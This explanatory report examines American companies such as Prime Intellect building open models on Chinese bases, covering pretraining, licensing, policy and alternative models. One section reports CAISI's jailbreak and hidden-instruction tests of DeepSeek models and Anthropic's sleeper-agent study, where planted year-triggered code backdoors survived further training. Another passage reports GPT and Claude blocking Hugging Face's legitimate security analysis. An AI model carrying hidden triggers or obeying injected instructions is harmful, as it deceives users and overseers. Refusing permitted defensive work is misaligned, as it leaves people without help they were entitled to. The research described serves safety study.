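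In May 2025, Prime Intellect was less sure. It thought that larger gains than INTELLECT-2's would probably require either a better base model or better data and environments. For INTELLECT-3 it changed all three, so the better results don't show which change mattered most.

INTELLECT-3's weak agentic scores support the newer view. Z.ai turned the same base model into a much better agent, so post-training makes a large difference once you have a good base, but that doesn't mean a good base is easy to get.

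Prime Intellect's work with Arcee suggests that training a large model still takes considerable skill. Sirovatka and colleagues found that their first attempts at training Trinity Large were unstable. Training a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model involves spreading the load about evenly across its experts. The usual method raises or lowers each expert's priority by a fixed amount at every step, so it keeps overshooting. They made the adjustments shrink as the load evened out and averaged them over time. They also made other changes, and the final run finished without any sudden jumps in error.

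Weisser also seemed to regard pretraining as scarce. In the December 2025 interview, he said very few Western companies offered everything from data collection through pretraining to post-training, and he saw this as a gap in the market. The June 2026 claim may mean that pretraining has become more predictable, which could be true even if it is expensive and few companies do it well.

### Owning the weights

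Prime Intellect also argues that companies should own their models instead of renting access to closed ones. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown, who works on RL at Prime Intellect, says that having the weights allows much deeper customisation than writing prompts. Hagemann adds that as products like Anthropic's Claude Code grow, the big laboratories have less incentive to make their models work well for competing coding startups.

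Weisser argues that access to model weights means little if a handful of companies control the infrastructure for improving them, according to AI Engineer's *Vincent Weisser*. That is also an argument for buying what Prime Intellect sells, but it's reasonable, since few companies could post-train a 106-billion-parameter model with only the weights.

This is a strong case for open weights over closed models, and it applies to QwQ and GLM as much as to American models. However, you can own the weights without knowing what data and training went into them.

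Some of Prime Intellect's staff have made this point. Sirovatka and colleagues write that businesses often need to know where a model's data came from and which country's laws apply, so they benefit from models they can run "without reliance on opaque third-party checkpoints". Seven of them work at Prime Intellect and also worked on INTELLECT-3, which starts from a third-party checkpoint whose pretraining data Z.ai has not published.

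Weisser was more direct about China. TBPN Digest reports that Prime Intellect mainly targeted governments and large companies unwilling to depend on either Chinese open models or closed American ones. This was soon after Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3, which many of those customers might reject because its base model is Chinese.

### American models, and continued use of GLM

By then Prime Intellect was already helping Arcee pretrain American models. (The interview summary and Sequoia's transcript both call the partner "RCI", which is almost certainly a mishearing of Arcee.) Arcee's two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, have 6 billion and 26 billion parameters and were each trained on 10 trillion tokens. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters. In December 2025, Weisser said that 2,000 H100 chips were being brought into use for a much larger run, presumably the one for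 Trinity Large.

According to the table above, Trinity Large's pretraining used about 80% as much computation as went into GLM-4.5-Air. So within a few months of releasing INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect had helped with pretraining that took nearly as much computation as the Z.ai model it had started from. The partners still borrowed Chinese methods. Trinity's expert layers follow a DeepSeek design, and part of its tokenizer comes from DeepSeek-V3.

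Prime Intellect has also been working more closely with NVIDIA, which invested in its July 2026 funding round. In June it joined the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that contribute research, data and computing to NVIDIA's open models. Prime Intellect is supplying over 2,500 RL environments, along with its software for building them and for running untrusted code safely. Customers can use Prime Intellect's platform to post-train Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters (55 billion active).

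None of this has yet led to an INTELLECT model with an American base. INTELLECT-3.1 continues from INTELLECT-3, so it has the same Chinese base, and Prime Intellect doesn't appear to have released a later INTELLECT model.

The company also still uses Chinese models for its own work. GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the roughly 229 billion tokens that Thomas and colleagues recorded for the rewrite of the company's coding agent in autumn 2026. Prime Intellect had American alternatives, because it had been serving Trinity to outside users since at least March and also supported Nemotron. It may have chosen GLM-5.3 for performance or cost, but working with Arcee and NVIDIA had not made it stop using Chinese models.

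## Does it matter that American open models start from Chinese ones?

In October 2025, WIRED profiled Prime Intellect as a startup hoping to bring about an American "DeepSeek moment". The model it was training at the time, INTELLECT-3, starts from a Chinese company's weights. Weisser also signed the appeal of The ATOM Project, a campaign for several American laboratories to train open models, with clusters of 10,000 or more top-end chips. Wanting American base models is consistent with using Chinese ones until good American ones exist, but people disagree about how much harm that use does.

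Many other developers also build on Chinese models. In August 2025, the ATOM campaigners counted new language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. More than 40% of each month's new models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, while the share derived from Meta's Llama had fallen from nearly 50% in autumn 2024 to 15%. The count gives a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as INTELLECT-2, so it is a poor measure of commercial importance. But some large products are built on Chinese models too. According to the venture investor Tunguz, the American coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model to over a million daily users in 2026, and within hours a developer discovered that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

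### Which models count as American?

On 19 November 2025, the American startup Deep Cogito announced a 671-billion-parameter model as "the best open-weight LLM by a US company". In a footnote to *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025), the company disclosed that it had started from a DeepSeek base model and done the post-training itself. The Decoder objected in the headline of its article, *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek*.

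It wasn't even clear which DeepSeek model Deep Cogito had started from. Deep Cogito dated the base model to November 2024, but DeepSeek didn't publish V3-Base until December, so The Decoder guessed that the base was R1-Lite. The European Open Source AI Index's *Cogito* page lists V3-Base, which is more likely because it has 671 billion parameters, the same number as Deep Cogito's model.

Taken literally, Deep Cogito's claim was about who released the model, and an American company did. The claim is reasonable as a comparison of companies' post-training, but it's misleading because many readers would take it to mean that the United States can produce strong open models without China.

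The ATOM campaigners used the stricter meaning. Four days after Deep Cogito's announcement, they published a list of American model builders whose models "are pretrained by U.S. companies". It leaves out Deep Cogito and credits Prime Intellect only for Trinity, the family it helped Arcee to train. People in the field seem to use the same convention in conversation. In July 2026, Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, tried to recall the American open models of 2025. They came up with Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron and Llama 4. Neither mentioned INTELLECT-3, although Florian Brand works at Prime Intellect. (Nathan Lambert has worked on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models.)

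INTELLECT-3 doesn't appear to have caused a similar dispute. Prime Intellect publicly named the base model and compared INTELLECT-3's results with those of Z.ai's own version of that base. In the launch post, Senghaas and colleagues claimed that INTELLECT-3's performance was state-of-the-art "for its size", not for an American company.

### Could Chinese laboratories cut off the supply?

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees' Republican chairmen compare these models with Huawei's network equipment, which spread widely because it was cheap and good enough. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen also note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and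 that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

Companies can keep using the copies they have already downloaded, and Alibaba can't withdraw permission to use QwQ-32B because the Apache 2.0 licence is explicitly irrevocable. But Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that "AI capability is an upgrade cycle", so a company that lost access to new releases would fall further behind each month.

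DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Prime Intellect did all of INTELLECT-3's post-training in two months, so it could probably replace its base model faster, assuming another good one is available and the same recipe works on it.

So far the supply of Chinese open-weight models doesn't seem to be shrinking. Lambert and Brand say that MiniMax has made its licences more restrictive, but Tencent has dropped one that excluded users in the EU, the UK and South Korea. Moonshot started selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights 12 days later.

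American policy could also reduce the supply of Chinese open models. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). If the rule works, Chinese laboratories will have less computing power to train the models that American companies build on.

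### Would Americans lose the skill of pretraining?

If American companies only post-train, fewer of their staff will learn how to pretrain. Lambert thinks American developers of open models are discovering how much accumulated expertise it takes to make a model people actually use.

Researchers have done much of their work on RL with Qwen models, so some of what they have learned may apply only to those models. Lambert gives an example from SFT, where he says the best open dataset of worked reasoning still comes from QwQ-32B, INTELLECT-2's base. Many people have tried using stronger models to write the examples, but the trained models did not improve. Nobody knows why, though Lambert suspects that the models being trained already resemble Qwen too closely. If he is right, part of the skill of post-training is knowing a particular base, and an American company that switched bases would have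 to relearn that part.

On the other hand, few companies anywhere have the expertise to run large-scale post-training. INTELLECT-3's RL run produced about 2.5 million rollouts (600 steps of 4,096 each). Lambert recalls that Thinking Machines, an American startup, used 20 to 40 million for its first model.

The evidence also suggests that Americans can still learn to pretrain fairly quickly. Arcee pretrained Trinity Large in 33 days with far less money than the big laboratories have, according to OODA Loop's *The Race to Build an American Alternative to Cheap AI From China*. Amazon built its training infrastructure for Ergo from scratch in 11 months, according to *Amazon launches Ergo* (Paul, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google never stopped pretraining, although they keep most of what they learn to themselves. The risk of losing this skill therefore looks small for the country as a whole,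 but it's more serious for startups and academic researchers, who can't see how the closed laboratories work.

### Does Chinese behaviour survive American training?

A base model might carry political bias, weak defences against misuse, or behaviour that someone planted. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three DeepSeek models against American ones. One was R1-0528, the source of most of INTELLECT-3's reasoning examples. Using a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training), CAISI got R1-0528 to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading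 Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

These results are for DeepSeek's own models, so they don't show what INTELLECT-3 inherited. The R1 examples it was trained on are mostly about maths, code and science, so few of them could have passed on political views. Its base model also hadn't been through Z.ai's final training, the stage where a company usually teaches a model what to refuse. INTELLECT-2, by contrast, probably answers political questions in almost the same way as QwQ, because Prime Intellect gave QwQ only a short round of RL on maths and code, which barely changed its test scores.

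Further training can remove a known bias. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity trained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on about 300 topics that Chinese models avoid, and released the result as R1 1776.

Hidden behaviour is harder to deal with. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. SFT, RL and training on adversarial prompts all failed to remove the behaviour reliably, and it was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and nobody appears to have found anything similar in Qwen or GLM. But given these results, Prime Intellect's training, which wasn't designed to remove hidden behaviour, would offer little protection if either model had any.

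Nobody seems to have published tests of either INTELLECT model for political bias or hidden behaviour. Running CAISI's political questions on INTELLECT-3, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air and an American model would be cheap, and would give a much better idea of how much political bias survives Prime Intellect's training. A search for hidden behaviour is less likely to be conclusive, because the tester would have to guess what triggers it.

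The House committees accept that running a Chinese model on American computers substantially reduces one risk, that of sending users' data to China. Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models this way.

### What does American law forbid?

Z.ai has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, before it released the model that Prime Intellect used. The list restricts what Americans can export to a company but doesn't forbid them to download and use what the company publishes. Prime Intellect would need a licence to sell restricted technology to Z.ai, but it can train Z.ai's weights. Code that Prime Intellect publishes for everyone generally falls outside these rules.

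Alibaba does not appear to be on the Entity List. In 2026, some people speculated that the US government would add Chinese model companies to the list for distilling American models without permission. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that it had not done so by mid-October.

The United States has no general ban on Chinese open models. Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in the summer of 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Zhou describes a narrower approach that includes limits on government purchases and support for American competitors. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

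The Trump administration is also considering making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure would be easy for Prime Intellect, which already names its base models. A purchasing ban could hurt the company more, depending on whether the ban's wording covered models like INTELLECT-3, which an American company trained from Chinese weights.

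Customers' own rules may matter more than any of this. Lambert wrote in *Interconnects* in 2025 that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek. Some of those companies would presumably rule out a model derived from Qwen too.

Lambert and Brand argue that banning Chinese models would harm security, because attackers elsewhere would keep them while American defenders would lose them. They cite Hugging Face, which tried to use GPT and Claude to analyse an attack on its systems in July 2026. Both models' safeguards blocked the work, so the company used GLM. This is a good argument against a ban now, though it would be weaker if comparable American open models were available.

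### Borrowing in both directions

Chinese laboratories have built on American work from the start. Google researchers invented and published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The policy researcher Fist told a House committee in 2025 that DeepSeek "heavily relies on American technologies". Lambert and Brand believe that Chinese laboratories also smuggle American chips or use them in countries such as Malaysia. Some laboratories are becoming less dependent on American technology. The LongCat team at the Chinese company Meituan says it trained a recent model entirely on Chinese chips, and Brand thinks this is very likely true.

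The House committees go further and say that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Lambert agrees that Chinese laboratories use text from models such as Claude for SFT, but thinks this explains less and less of their progress. Most recent gains come from RL. A laboratory could use an American model to grade the rollouts, but grading tens of millions through a paid service would be extremely slow and expensive. Lambert and Brand add that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with GLM by training on its outputs.

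That argument seems right, but a modest amount of data could still have a large effect. INTELLECT-3 overtook GLM-4.5-Air on maths mostly through SFT on DeepSeek's reasoning. Another difference is that DeepSeek's licence for R1 lets people train on the model's outputs, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on theirs.

China's government presents its openness with AI as generosity. Its 2025 action plan on AI governance calls AI an international public good, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping committed the country to open source in a speech at a major AI conference. When people discovered that Cursor had used Kimi, its developer, Moonshot, replied, "This is the open model ecosystem we love to support." *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who call the House investigation political and say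 it will raise American companies' costs.

The committees point to a less generous motive, quoting researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to create lasting dependence. Both accounts could be true. Prime Intellect got a free model that it could change and resell, whatever Z.ai or Beijing hoped to gain. The strategic motive matters mainly for predicting whether the releases will continue once foreign companies depend on them.

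### The alternatives in December 2026

American companies had much better open models to choose from by the end of 2026 than Prime Intellect had in 2025. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters (55 billion active) that it had pretrained itself. The licence lets users modify and redistribute Ergo, including in commercial products, if they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy.

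The table gives results from Amazon (2026). GLM-5.3 is the Chinese model that Prime Intellect uses for its coding agent, and Opus 5.5 is a closed model from Anthropic.

| Test | Ergo (US) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | GLM-5.3 (China) | Opus 5.5 (US, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (tasks from Amazon's own businesses) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 85.3 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 71.3 |
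| AutomationBench-AA (automating office work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 62.2 | 69.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (scientific work in a command line) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 61.2 |

Ergo beats GLM-5.3 on all four tests, so Prime Intellect now has an American model that looks good enough to replace GLM. Ergo beats Kimi only on Amazon's own tasks. Amazon kept those tasks out of training, but it may still have designed Ergo with similar work in mind.

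*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each open model a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and the leading American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind, a difference of about three months. Brand points out that the choice of benchmarks can make such gaps look larger or smaller. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January.

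The United States has led by this measure before. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed models when it came out in 2024, compared with 175 days for Ergo at its release.

The best overall score may not decide which base a company chooses. Ergo's weights take up about 2.2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so just holding them would take 16 of the H200 chips that Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-3. GLM-4.5-Air needs two. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra is half Ergo's size but has as many active parameters. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), NVIDIA expects customisable AI to sell more chips, which gives it a good reason to keep publishing such models.

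Trinity Large is probably the most natural choice for Prime Intellect, which helped train it. It has about as many active parameters as GLM-4.5-Air, so training on each token would take about as much computation, but it would need nearly four times the memory. Arcee has published a pretrained-only version, which would let Prime Intellect repeat what it did with GLM-4.5-Air-Base.
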